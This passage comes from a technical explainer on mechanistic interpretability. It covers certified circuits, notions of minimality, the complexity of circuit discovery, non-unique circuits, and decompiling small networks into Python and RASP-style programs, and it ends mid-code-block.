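| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 |

Sampling took less than half a second per circuit. The certified circuits were all robust by construction, because the search never removed a unit without a proof. The sampled circuits often failed on images almost identical to the ones used to find them. Certification mostly added units. On average, the certified digit circuits contained about four neurons that the sampled ones lacked, and left out fewer than one that the sampled ones had.

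For one picture of a bird, the certified circuit kept an extra filter in the first layer. This filter responded strongly to the area below the bird, where a tiny change to the image had broken the sampled circuit. The other filters kept in that layer responded weakly or negatively there.

The circuits stay small partly because the input regions are small. For the digits, each pixel could change by at most 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised this to 0.05, none of the sampled circuits were robust, and the certified ones kept an average of 29 of the 31 neurons. For TaxiNet, raising the limit from 0.005 to 0.01 left almost all 8 filters in the circuit. A circuit guaranteed to hold over a useful range of images might therefore be no simpler than the full network.

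For the classifiers, the guarantee also limits only the difference in the correct class's score, to 2 for digits and photographs and to 5 for traffic signs, so the circuit could still choose another class. A separate experiment on the digits required the correct class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. Under this condition, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust, but the certified circuits needed 12 neurons on average instead of 5.

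For patching-robustness, the researchers compared certified circuits with uncertified ones found using zero or mean patching. Between 33% and 63% of the uncertified circuits were robust, depending on the network and the type of patching. The certified circuits were of similar size and took about 3 to 90 minutes each. For CIFAR-10, the certified circuits kept 66 of the 72 filters, and the verifier timed out on 31% of the checks on uncertified circuits.

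The patching test can be too easy to pass. The replacement values come from images very close to the original, so the removed parts still carry most of their information about it. If the region contained only the original image, the removed parts would keep their exact values, and even an empty circuit would pass. Hadad and colleagues got an empty circuit in one run of a related experiment and left it out of their results. The test can show that a circuit produces the network's behavior without the other parts only if the replacement values vary enough to remove those parts' information about the input.

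### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers want small circuits because they are easier to read and to rewrite as code. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal", using a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, that are each 0 or 1. The network combines six components with XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal:

`v1 = x2    v2 = v3 = x1    v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2    v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0`

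`output = v1 ⊕ v2 ⊕ v3 ⊕ v4 ⊕ v5 ⊕ v6 = x2`

The equal pairs cancel, so the output is always x2. A circuit counts as faithful here if it returns x2 for all four possible inputs when every removed component is set to 0.

- A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one component whose removal breaks it. The whole network qualifies, because removing v1 changes the output, although v6 does nothing.
- A locally minimal circuit breaks if any single component goes. The circuit {v1, v2, v3} qualifies, but removing v2 and v3 together would leave v1, which works alone.
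- In a subset-minimal circuit, no smaller selection of its components works. The circuit {v2, v4} qualifies because x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x2, and neither component is enough by itself.
- A cardinally minimal circuit has the fewest components of any faithful circuit. The only one here is {v1}.

Removing components one at a time can leave a circuit much larger than the smallest one. Starting with v6 and working down to v1, the search drops v6 without harm. Removing any one of the other five then changes the output, because each pair cancels only when both of its members are present. The search therefore stops with five components, even though one would be enough. Hadad and colleagues give these five as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit, but the set also meets the stricter definition of local minimality.

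The search fails because adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful: {v1} is faithful, {v1, v2} is not, and {v1, v2, v3} is again. A faithfulness test is monotonic if any circuit containing a faithful one is also faithful. With a monotonic test, removing components one at a time always produces a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller faithful circuit without component c. When the search tried removing c, the remaining components included all of that smaller circuit, so they would have passed the test and the search would have dropped c.

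Hadad and colleagues proved that requiring input-robustness and patching-robustness together gives a monotonic test under two conditions. First, the region that supplies the replacement values must contain the region of inputs. Second, taking some components' values from one input and the rest from another must always give a combination that a single input could have produced. The XOR network fails the second condition because v2 and v3 always have the same value, so taking them from different inputs can give a combination that never occurs. Trained networks also contain parts whose values depend on each other, so the proof of minimality may not apply to them.

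If the test is monotonic, researchers can also find the smallest faithful circuit by looking for groups of components whose removal breaks the full network. Every faithful circuit must include at least one member of each such group, so the smallest set of components that includes a member of every group is the smallest faithful circuit. Using only some of the groups gives a lower limit on its size. Hadad and colleagues checked groups of up to three neurons in the digit network, which took thousands of verifier calls per image. Some circuits from the one-at-a-time search matched the lower limit, so they were as small as possible, assuming the test is monotonic.

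### The difficulty of finding small circuits

Better search methods are unlikely to remove this computational burden entirely. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that, for networks made only of MLP layers, finding a circuit below a given size that matches the network on a single input is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to such a problem, but most computer scientists believe no method can always find one quickly.

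The problem becomes harder still if the circuit must match the network on every possible input, because even checking a proposed circuit then means searching the inputs for a mismatch. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and no efficient method can guarantee finding a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

Quasi-minimal circuits are much easier to find, at least for a single input. The full network works and an empty one does not, so removing neurons one at a time in a fixed order must at some point turn a working circuit into a failing one. Binary search finds such a point in about 10 checks for 1,000 neurons, while a single pass that tries every neuron takes 1,000. However, the resulting circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing.

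Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular methods such as ACDC are fast because they solve this easier problem. That would explain why the circuits these methods find can look convincing on test prompts but fail on others or contain unnecessary parts.

These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but think the evidence so far is against it. They still say their results should not stop interpretability research, and they suggest looking for easier questions that are still useful. One example is testing whether a behaviour survives removing any combination of neurons from a small, chosen group. Modern solvers also work well on many large instances of NP-complete problems.

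For verified code, checking a circuit matters more than finding the smallest one. Unnecessary parts make the program longer, but they don't invalidate a bound on how much the circuit differs from the network. Proving that bound over a large set of inputs is also hard in the worst case.

### Several circuits for one network

Even a perfect search may not give a unique answer. The XOR network has five subset-minimal circuits: v1 alone, and the four pairs that combine v2 or v3 with v4 or v5. Translating them into code gives two different programs:

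```python
def copy_input(x1, x2):
    return x2

def cancel_input(x1, x2):
    return x1 ^ (x1 ^ x2)
```

Both return the network's output for every input, but they describe different procedures.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in small networks trained on toy tasks, where they could check every candidate explanation. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), they generally found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. For example, a component that computes "a and b" computes "a or b" if the reader swaps which values count as true and false.

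Later work suggests that larger models have the same problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that, when every subset of selected neuron groups was tested in language models from three families, alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and rarer when it was high. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect alternatives. A large network has so many possible subsets of connections that some with little overlap must produce nearly the same output. If the model's top answer leads by a clear margin, the small difference between those outputs does not change the prediction.

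One reply is that these circuits are versions of a single mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, changing the inputs for the same task produced circuits with different structures but interchangeable functions. On this view, a discovery algorithm finds one circuit from a set of equivalent ones. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which measures how often claims about circuits change under reasonable choices of analysis, accepts this as the strongest objection to its design.

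Better experiments can also narrow the choice of circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network in which A and B each copy the input, and the output is "A or B". Either copy alone reproduces the output, and so do both together. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves A and B tied. But if a researcher sets A to 0 in the full network, the output does not change, whereas a circuit containing only A would fail. Setting B to 0 likewise rules out the circuit containing only B. Only the circuit with both copies predicts every result. Researchers who cannot run such experiments should report that either pathway would fit, instead of choosing one.

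*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that some non-uniqueness is unavoidable because the same circuit can have a different interpretation at each level of detail. Comparing two interpretations requires fixing that level. Otherwise, any two models with the same outputs would count as working in the same way.

The choice between equivalent circuits does not matter for a proof about outputs. Any specification of what the XOR network returns is true of both programs or of neither. The choice does matter when a specification refers to something inside the network, or when engineers use the program to predict the effect of changing the network. For example, disabling v1 would make the XOR network always return 0, but a reader of `cancel_input` would expect no change.

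## Recovering whole programs from small networks

A circuit usually explains what a network does on one kind of prompt, but a program has to handle every input in its declared domain, including inputs of different lengths, with the same code. Two automatic methods have recovered complete programs from small networks that do a single job, such as adding binary numbers or copying a string. One method works on recurrent networks and the other on transformers.

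### From a recurrent network to Python

Michaud and colleagues called their 2024 method MIPS, for "mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis". It works on recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a vector that carries information from each step to the next:

`h_i = f(h_(i−1), x_i)`

`y_i = g(h_i)`

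Here x_i is the current item, h_i is the hidden state, y_i is the output, and f and g are small networks. A loop in ordinary code has the same structure, because it updates a few variables on each pass. To write the loop, MIPS must identify the variables that the hidden state encodes and the formulas that f and g compute.

The method first searches for the smallest network that can do the task, because a smaller network leaves less to interpret. It trains five networks of each size it tries and looks for the smallest size at which at least one gets every example in a test batch of 65,536 right. For the task of outputting the number from k steps earlier, the smallest network had a hidden state with k + 1 entries, just enough to hold the current number and the k before it.

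The weights of such a network still look random, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. Stretching or rotating the hidden state doesn't change the output if the next layer undoes the change. MIPS applies such changes to bring many of the weights to 0 or 1, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. In the code for adding up the last five numbers, this step replaced five update formulas full of constants such as 190 and 480 with code that stored the last five numbers and added them.

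Next, MIPS looks for whole numbers or bits in the hidden states. It runs the network on the training examples and records every state. Suppose the hidden state has one entry, which takes only the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, and the largest number that divides all of them is 1.5. The values therefore fit the formula

`h = 1.5 · k + 0.2    with k = 1, 2, 4, 5`

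and k is the variable that the program needs. None of the examples produced k = 3, but the formula shows where it would be. Real hidden states are noisy, so MIPS accepts a divisor that leaves only a small remainder.

The starting point is arbitrary, because k = 0, 1, 3, 4 with an offset of 1.7 fits equally well. This can leave odd constants in the code. In the program that adds the last two numbers, one variable holds 99 minus the previous number, and a formula later subtracts the variable from 99 to recover that number.

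If the hidden states form tight clusters and the number of clusters is a power of two, MIPS treats them as bits. Two bits give four clusters, and there are 24 ways to label them 00, 01, 10 and 11. MIPS tries every labelling and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. Three bits have 40,320 possible labellings and four have about 21 trillion, so this step cannot scale to many bits.

At this point f and g are lookup tables, and MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce them. For bits, it writes the table as a logical formula and checks whether the result depends only on how many of the inputs are 1. For whole numbers, it tries a linear formula first and then every formula of up to six symbols.

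### The carry bit in binary addition

One network learned to add two binary numbers, reading one bit of each at a time from the lowest bit up. Its hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS turned into two bits. With the variables renamed, the extracted program is:

```python
def add(s, t):
    carry = 0
    result = []
    for c, d in zip(s, t):
        result.append(carry ^ c ^ d)
        carry = int(carry + c + d > 1)
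    return result
```

The symbol `^` is XOR. To add 3 and 1, the program receives the bits 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0. The first pair gives 0 and sets the carry to 1. The second pair and the carry give 0 and another carry, and the third pair and the carry give 1. The result is 0, 0, 1, which is 4. The network learned this method, which schoolchildren learn for decimal numbers, from examples alone. MIPS named the carry `b`, so a person still had to recognise it as the carry.

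Michaud and colleagues translated this program into Dafny by hand, added a specification and proved that the program adds correctly. The specification requires lists of exactly ten bits, so the proof applies to 1,048,576 pairs of numbers. The proof covers only the program, and the evidence that the network does the same comes from test samples. There are few enough pairs to run the network on all of them, which would have shown whether it matches the program on every input the specification allows.

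### Where MIPS failed

MIPS produced a fully accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 from examples by writing the code directly, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed. Michaud and colleagues had excluded any task that their recurrent networks could not learn perfectly, so all 30 of MIPS's failures were on networks that gave the right answers.

Some of these networks were too noisy for the search to recover a formula. One had learned to subtract the absolute value of the previous number from the absolute value of the current one. Its hidden states were close to a grid, but a few entries in the resulting lookup table were wrong. A person could guess the formula from the table, but the search rejects any formula that disagrees with even one entry it checks.

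Other networks did not use discrete states. A network that reports whether 0 or 1 has been more common so far can keep a continuous running quantity in its hidden state, and rounding that quantity to whole numbers destroys the information. MIPS also failed on running maximums and on addition in bases 3 to 7, although a programmer could code either task in a few lines.

Even a correct program could be harder to read than necessary. For the bitwise AND of two lists, MIPS generated a loop with two variables and a formula of six clauses. The formula is correct for every input, but the shorter expression `c and d` gives the same results.

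### A language with the structure of a transformer

A Python loop fits a transformer poorly because a transformer does not pass a single hidden state along a list. RASP, a language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, fits better. Other researchers have since defined several dialects of it. In B-RASP, every value is true or false. C-RASP programs can count the earlier positions that meet a condition and compare the counts.

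Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, defined another dialect, D-RASP, that follows the arithmetic of a real transformer closely enough for an exact translation. A program starts with two variables. At each position, `token` records which token is there and `pos` records the position's number. Both are "one-hot" vectors, which have a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Four operations build everything else:

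- `select` gives a score to each pair of positions, `score(i, j) = q(i)ᵀ · M · k(j)`, where q and k are variables and M is a table of numbers. If q and k are both `token`, the formula just looks up the entry of M for those two tokens.
- `aggregate` turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of a variable over the current and earlier positions. Together, `select` and `aggregate` do the work of an attention head.
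- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position separately, as an MLP layer does.
- `project` turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

A program that finds the most frequent character in a string needs three lines:

```
1. a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
2. logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
3. prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Huang and colleagues extracted this program from a trained transformer. Line 1 has no scores, so it gives every position the same weight. For the string "babcb", `a1` is 3/5 for "b" and 1/5 each for "a" and "c", ignoring the markers at the start and end of the input. Line 2 uses these shares as the output scores, and line 3 converts the scores to probabilities, so "b" is the most likely output.

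### An exact translation and its size

Any transformer built like GPT-2 that meets one condition has an equivalent D-RASP program, which gives exactly the same output on every input. The proof also shows how to write the program from the weights.

The recipe works because a transformer adds everything to the residual stream. At the start, the stream at each position is a sum of two parts, E · token + P · pos, where E and P are matrices of learned weights. An attention head scores two positions by multiplying their streams, with another matrix W between them. A product of two sums is a sum of four products:

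`tokenᵀ(EᵀWE)token + tokenᵀ(EᵀWP)pos + posᵀ(PᵀWE)token + posᵀ(PᵀWP)pos`

Each product becomes one line of `select`. The matrix EᵀWE has a row and a column for every token, so a person can read it as a table of which tokens attend to which. The network's own coordinates, which have no clear meaning, no longer appear, so a network with 16 numbers per position and one with 256 can give essentially the same program.

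The recipe keeps a separate variable for every path through the network, so the number of variables grows exponentially with depth. With four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number by ten. Each variable can bypass the heads or pass through any one of them, which gives five times as many variables, and splitting the MLP layer into one function per variable then doubles the total. In a four-layer network, the 2 starting variables become 20, 200, 2,000 and then 20,000. Attention compares variables in pairs, so each of the four heads in the last layer needs 2,000 × 2,000 lines of `select`.

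The complete translation of one such network, trained to find the most frequent character, has 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced it to three lines, essentially the same as the three left after pruning the 56-line translation of a one-layer network.

### Replacing layer normalisation

The condition in the theorem concerns layer normalisation, the step that keeps the network's vectors at a steady size. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which is different for every input. The contribution of one path then depends on all the others, so the sum no longer splits into separate lines. Huang and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by a constant:

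`(x − mean) / sd · γ + β    becomes    (x − mean) · γ′ + β`

Here γ and β are learned in training, and the researchers train the constant γ′ to change the network's predictions as little as possible. Attribution graphs also freeze these divisors, but at their values for one prompt, while these constants have to work for every input.

Baroni and colleagues showed in 2025 that language models can work without the varying divisor, with little loss of performance, after some further training. Huang and colleagues fit only the constants and leave the network's other weights unchanged. The replacement is rarely exact in a trained network, so the translation is exact for the modified network but approximate for the original.

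### Pruning millions of lines

Huang and colleagues prune in stages to avoid writing out the millions of lines. They start with the connections between whole components, since each connection stands for many lines. As in Gao and colleagues' pruning, an optimiser switches off as many connections as it can. It replaces each missing signal with a constant vector, chosen to keep the predictions close to the original. The researchers then expand the remaining connections into separate paths and prune again, and finally do the same for the pairs of variables in each `select`.

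The last stage replaces the learned tables and functions, where possible, with simple ones from a library. For example, `k==q` selects positions where two variables match, and another entry keeps only the largest value in a vector. Huang and colleagues accept a replacement if the program still agrees well enough with the network. This worked for about a third of the `select` and `project` operations and 19% of the MLP functions. The others remain as learned numbers, and a person must work out what they do from pictures of their inputs and outputs.

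The program for sorting a list has one of these leftover learned functions. The program's first two lines collect the numbers larger than the current one, giving the most weight to the smallest. The learned function then produces the next number. From a dozen sample inputs, the researchers concluded that it picks the entry with the most weight, or ends the list if no entry stands out. That description is plausible, but a proof would have to use the function itself.

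### A program for copying a string

The clearest result comes from a two-layer transformer that copies a list of up to 150 different numbers. Given 14, 23, 6, 9 and a separator, it should write 14, 23, 6, 9 and an end marker. Leaving out the special rules for markers, the program is:

```
1. s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
2. a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
3. s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
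4. a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
5. logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
6. logits2 = project(op=(out==END))
7. prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

Lines 1 and 2 read the token one position back and store it. At the position of 23, `a1` is 14, and at the position of 6 it is 23.

Lines 3 and 4 use these stored tokens to find what comes next. Suppose the model has just written 14. Line 3 finds the position where `a1` is 14, which holds 23, and line 4 fetches the 23. Line 5 makes 23 the most likely next token. At the separator, a special rule fetches the first number in the list. Line 6 adds a small preference for the end marker, which takes effect once there are no more numbers to copy.

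Lines 1 to 3 describe the rule that determines where the network attends. The "Aunt Sally" attribution graph left this rule out.

This program is easy to prove correct for copying if all the numbers are different, because only one position can match in line 3. If 14 appeared twice, followed once by 23 and once by 6, line 3 would match both positions and line 4 would return a mixture of 23 and 6. The declared domain must therefore exclude lists with repeats. For strings that may repeat single tokens but never a pair of adjacent tokens, Huang and colleagues extracted a longer program that matches on the last two tokens instead of one.

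### Counting brackets by their shares

Another program checks nested brackets up to four deep. At each point, the network has to say which symbols may come next. The first line averages over all tokens so far, so the program knows the share of opening and closing brackets but not their number. The start marker solves this problem. It appears exactly once, so its share is 1 divided by the length. A learned function allows another opening bracket only if

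`share of opening − share of closing < 4 × share of start marker`

Multiplying both sides by the length gives the intended rule, that fewer than four brackets are open. The function also allows a closing bracket if opening brackets outnumber closing ones and allows the string to end if the two shares are equal.

This design limits the declared domain in two ways. One bracket changes the shares by about 1 divided by the string's length, so the function has to detect smaller differences as strings get longer. The rule also assumes that the string so far is valid, as all the strings in the network's training were. After a closing bracket followed by an opening one, the shares are equal, so the program would let the string end even though the brackets don't match.

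### Which networks can be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They expected decompilation to work on networks that performed well on the longer inputs, because Zhou and colleagues (2024) had conjectured that if a short RASP program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will handle longer ones too. A short program applies the same rule at position 120 as at position 12, whereas a collection of tricks that happen to work on short inputs may fail on longer ones.

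In the main experiments on algorithmic tasks, the method worked on all the networks that handled longer inputs and no others. Eight of the eleven tasks had at least one such network. The other three tasks were copying strings with repeats, adding binary numbers, and deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s.

The researchers also tested the method on networks for 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as the nested brackets. The networks for 14 of the languages handled longer strings, and decompilation worked on 9 of these. It failed on the 3 networks that could not handle longer strings. In the 5 other failures, the network depended on the varying divisor in layer normalisation. One of these was the bracket language with a maximum depth of three, although the method succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve. The bracket task has a short program,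 so this failure came from how that particular network had learned it.

Further experiments showed that the connection is not strict. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of the eight tasks, changing only the random starting weights. For one task, they decompiled two networks even though none of the ten handled longer inputs well. For another, all ten handled longer inputs well, but only seven could be decompiled. They also tried to decompile six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, requiring the program to match the network only on short inputs. This worked for three of the six, but the resulting programs could not be used to explain why the networks failed on longer inputs.

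Repeating the training also gives evidence about whether a network has one correct description. Pruning the ten networks trained to find the most frequent character left seven different graphs, but all ten yielded the same program, because the code does not record which head or layer carries out each step. For other tasks, the networks yielded as many as four different programs.

### What 90% agreement means

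Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program agrees with the network on at least 90% of random test inputs. The two agree on an input if they make the same prediction at every position that counted in training, so one different token in a long list is a mismatch. This test is stricter than comparing average scores, but it still lets the program differ from the network on up to one input in ten.

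Agreement averaged 95% for the networks that they decompiled. Simplifying the tables and functions sometimes lowered it, as these examples show:

| Task | Agreement after pruning | Agreement after simplifying |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 98% | 99% |
| Sorting | 95% | 90% |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 94% | 91% |
| Counting from one number to another | 94% | 86% |
| Three interleaved majority votes | 92% | 80% |

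The last two programs are below the 90% threshold in their final, most readable form. In both cases, a network with a different architecture gave a program that stayed above it.

Even perfect agreement on samples would not prove that a program and a network are equivalent. There are more than 10^262 ways to order 150 different numbers, so testing cannot cover every input to the copying task. A proof about the copying program would apply to the network only if there were also a proven limit on how much the two can differ.

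The programs are also harder to verify than their length suggests. `aggregate` uses exponentials to compute its weights, and many of the tables and functions still contain learned numbers. Huang and colleagues proved that a D-RASP program can be rewritten in C-RASP if it rounds its values to a fixed precision, does not use `pos`, and has only certain permitted numbers in its tables. This may help because a verifier would then have to reason about counts and comparisons instead of exponentials. The copying program uses `pos` in its first line, so this result doesn't cover it.

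### Networks whose program is known in advance

A decompiler is easier to judge when the original program is known. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, makes this possible by compiling RASP programs into transformer weights. Baker (2023), Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) and Langosco and colleagues (2024) have all tried to recover the program from the weights.

Success on these networks is weak evidence of success on ordinary ones, because Tracr sets the weights to mirror the program's operations, while training only rewards correct outputs. Other researchers train modified transformers that convert directly into code. Huang and colleagues use standard transformers and training, but have no original program to compare their results with.

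In 2026, Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, combined ordinary training with a program known from theory. They trained a two-layer transformer to add 1 to a binary number, writing the highest bit first. A B-RASP program for this task computes three things for each output bit:

1. It retrieves the corresponding input bit.
2. It computes the carry, which is 1 only if all the lower input bits are 1.
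3. It combines the two with XOR to get the output bit.

Adding 1 to 1011 flips the lowest bit, as it does for any number. The carry into each of the next two bits is 1, so they flip too. The carry into the highest bit is 0, so it stays the same, and the result is 1100.

To test whether the trained network computes the same three values, Lu and colleagues searched for a direction in its activity that might hold each one. They then ran the network on two inputs and copied the activity along that direction from one run to the other. For example, the carry into the highest bit is 0 for 1011 and 1 for 0111, and the output at the highest bit of 1011 is 1. If the direction holds the carry, copying the activity along it from the 0111 run into the 1011 run should change that output to 0.

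For 16-bit numbers, the network's output changed as the program predicted in 96% to 98% of these swaps, depending on the value. Guessing would give 50%. The retrieved bit was clearest in the first attention layer, the carry in the first MLP and the output bit in the second MLP, as the program suggested. Across lengths from 8 to 24 bits, the scores ranged from 95% to 99%.

The optimiser chose each direction to make the swaps succeed, so it might have found a suitable direction for any program. Several controls make this unlikely. When Lu and colleagues replaced XOR in the program with AND or OR, the score for the output bit fell to between 52% and 54%. An untrained network scored about 50% on all three values. A network trained to subtract 1 scored 97% for retrieving the bit, which both tasks require, but close to 50% for the carry and the output.

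They also compared the swaps with linear probes, a common method that looks for a direction from which a value can be read. The probes read all three values with at least 97% accuracy, but swapping activity along their directions had the predicted effect only 68% to 82% of the time. Finding a value in the activity therefore does not show that the network uses it there.

The method can only test a program that someone has already written. Its results are also statistical, based on 1,000 test pairs for each value and position. The evidence about outputs is stronger. For numbers of up to 16 bits, the training and test sets together contained every possible input, and the network's test accuracy was 100% to the nearest percent. If it was exactly 100%, the network adds 1 correctly to every number of that length, whichever program it uses.

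## Writing programs for parts of a language model

A short program can describe a network that only copies strings, but a language model uses the same weights to translate, answer questions and write software. Researchers don't expect a short program to describe the whole model, so they write code for one part at a time, such as a circuit for one task, an attention head, an MLP layer or a single feature.

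### Two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers drew an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with 95. They also plotted how strongly each feature responded to each of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On one path through the graph, which handles approximate size, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On another, which handles the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The two paths meet in features that favour 95.

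A programmer could write this as three lines of pseudocode:

```
1. last   = ones_table[a % 10, b % 10]
2. rough  = about(a) + about(b)
3. answer = the number nearest to rough that ends in last
```

For 36 + 59, line 1 looks up 6 and 9 and returns 5. If line 2 returns 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95. Each line mixes evidence with guesswork:

| Line | Supported by the evidence | Guesswork |
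|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some features respond to particular pairs of last digits and affect the last digit of the answer | The table has a correct entry for all 100 pairs |
| 2 | A separate path carries the approximate size of the sum | What `about` computes, and how large its error can be |
| 3 | Both paths influence the answer | The model picks the nearest number |

The researchers found evidence that the paths are separate by reversing the sign of a group of features. Reversing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last-digit path but left the rough size mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The pseudocode therefore predicts which part of the answer will change, but not always what it will change to.

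Line 3 is the least certain. In the graph, each path raises the scores of the answers that fit it, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total. No step searches for the nearest number. The pseudocode also leaves out a third path of intermediate precision.

Whether the program adds correctly depends on the guess in line 2. Different numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so line 3 is sure to give the right answer only if `rough` is less than 5 away from the true sum. Rounding each number to the nearest ten is not precise enough. For example, 36 + 59 is 95, but the rounded numbers add up to 100, which is equally close to 95 and 105. A proof would need a limit on the error of `about`, and the graph does not provide one.

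The table in line 1 is there because the model can't detect a sum such as 5 with a single feature, and needs features for particular pairs of digits as an intermediate step. A feature becomes active when a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second passes a threshold. Suppose a single feature were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The contributions for those two pairs add up to the same amount as the contributions for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of the latter pairs must also pass the threshold. The feature would therefore also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

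Haiku also uses the circuit outside the declared domain. The feature for 6 and 9 is active in astronomical tables and in academic citations, where it helps Haiku predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The pseudocode is given `a` and `b`, but in a citation the model must first work out that it should add, and which numbers.

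### Other accounts of addition

Similar parts exist in open models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) identifies single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that track the last digit and the tens digit of a sum. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) traces addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons (0.2% of one MLP layer), which the model also uses for hours, months and weekdays. Keeping only those 28 neurons active in the layer reduced accuracy from 86% to 79% on questions about what time it will be in some number of hours. Disabling just the 28 reduced it to 48%, so a program based on these neurons would miss whatever lets the rest of the network still answer about half the questions.

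Different code can also describe the same behaviour. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a spiral that records both a number's size and its position in repeating cycles. They proposed that the models add by rotation, as on a clock. On a dial with ten positions, moving 9 steps on from 6 lands on 5. Line 1 would then be `(a + b) % 10`, calculated with angles and without a table. Both versions return the same digit for every pair. Anthropic's researchers regard the two accounts as largely compatible, but cycles do not describe some of the features they found, such as one for sums that start with 9.

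All of these accounts relied on people who knew what to look for. When Anthropic's researchers asked Haiku how it had reached 95, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in schools, so code based on its explanation would have implemented the wrong algorithm. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a test of automatic labelling on about 200 addition prompts. A language model sorted the features into 1,885 groups and named them, but only 12 of the names referred to a step in arithmetic. Most were labels such as "plus sign" or "year digits". The groups still scored well on standard measures of interpretability, so a good score does not show that someone could write the algorithm from the labels.

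### How a language model writes code for attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) automated the writing of programs that take a sentence and predict an attention head's pattern, the table of weights A_ij that sets how much position i copies from position j. They worked with GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B, Llama-3B and BERT, in which each token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

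The method first records an attention head's weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Most of the weights are tiny, so it keeps the largest 2.5% and lists them as pairs of tokens. In the list for one GPT-2 head, nearly every token attends to itself with a weight above 0.96. Claude Sonnet 4 receives the list in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens and writes a Python function meant to reproduce the pattern on new sentences. The function can use standard language-processing libraries to find, for example, the subject of a verb.

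The researchers run each program and compare its prediction P with the real pattern A, using a score called intersection over union:

`score = (sum over i, j of min(A_ij, P_ij)) / (sum over i, j of max(A_ij, P_ij))`

Suppose a token's real attention weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program predicts 1, 0 and 0. The smaller values from each pair add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the score is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. In general, a program that puts a share d of the attention on the wrong tokens scores (1 − d)/(1 + d), because each token's weights add up to 1.

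The researchers then showed Claude the sentences on which its program did best and worst, and Claude revised the program once. They kept whichever version scored better on sentences set aside for this comparison. This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in the four models, for about $150, or 9 cents per head. Finally, they tried every program in the library on each head and chose the one with the highest score.

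| Model | Heads | Average score of best program | Approximate share of attention misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 0.69 | 18% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 0.74 | 15% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 0.79 | 12% |

The paper's appendix gives lower averages of 0.61 for GPT-2 and 0.67 for TinyLlama, which would mean that about 24% and 20% of the attention is misplaced. The programs fitted BERT much less well. Hayes and colleagues suggest that larger models are easier to fit because each head has a narrower job. Another possible reason is that many heads mostly attend to the first token, a pattern that takes almost no code:

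```python
def first_token_head(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
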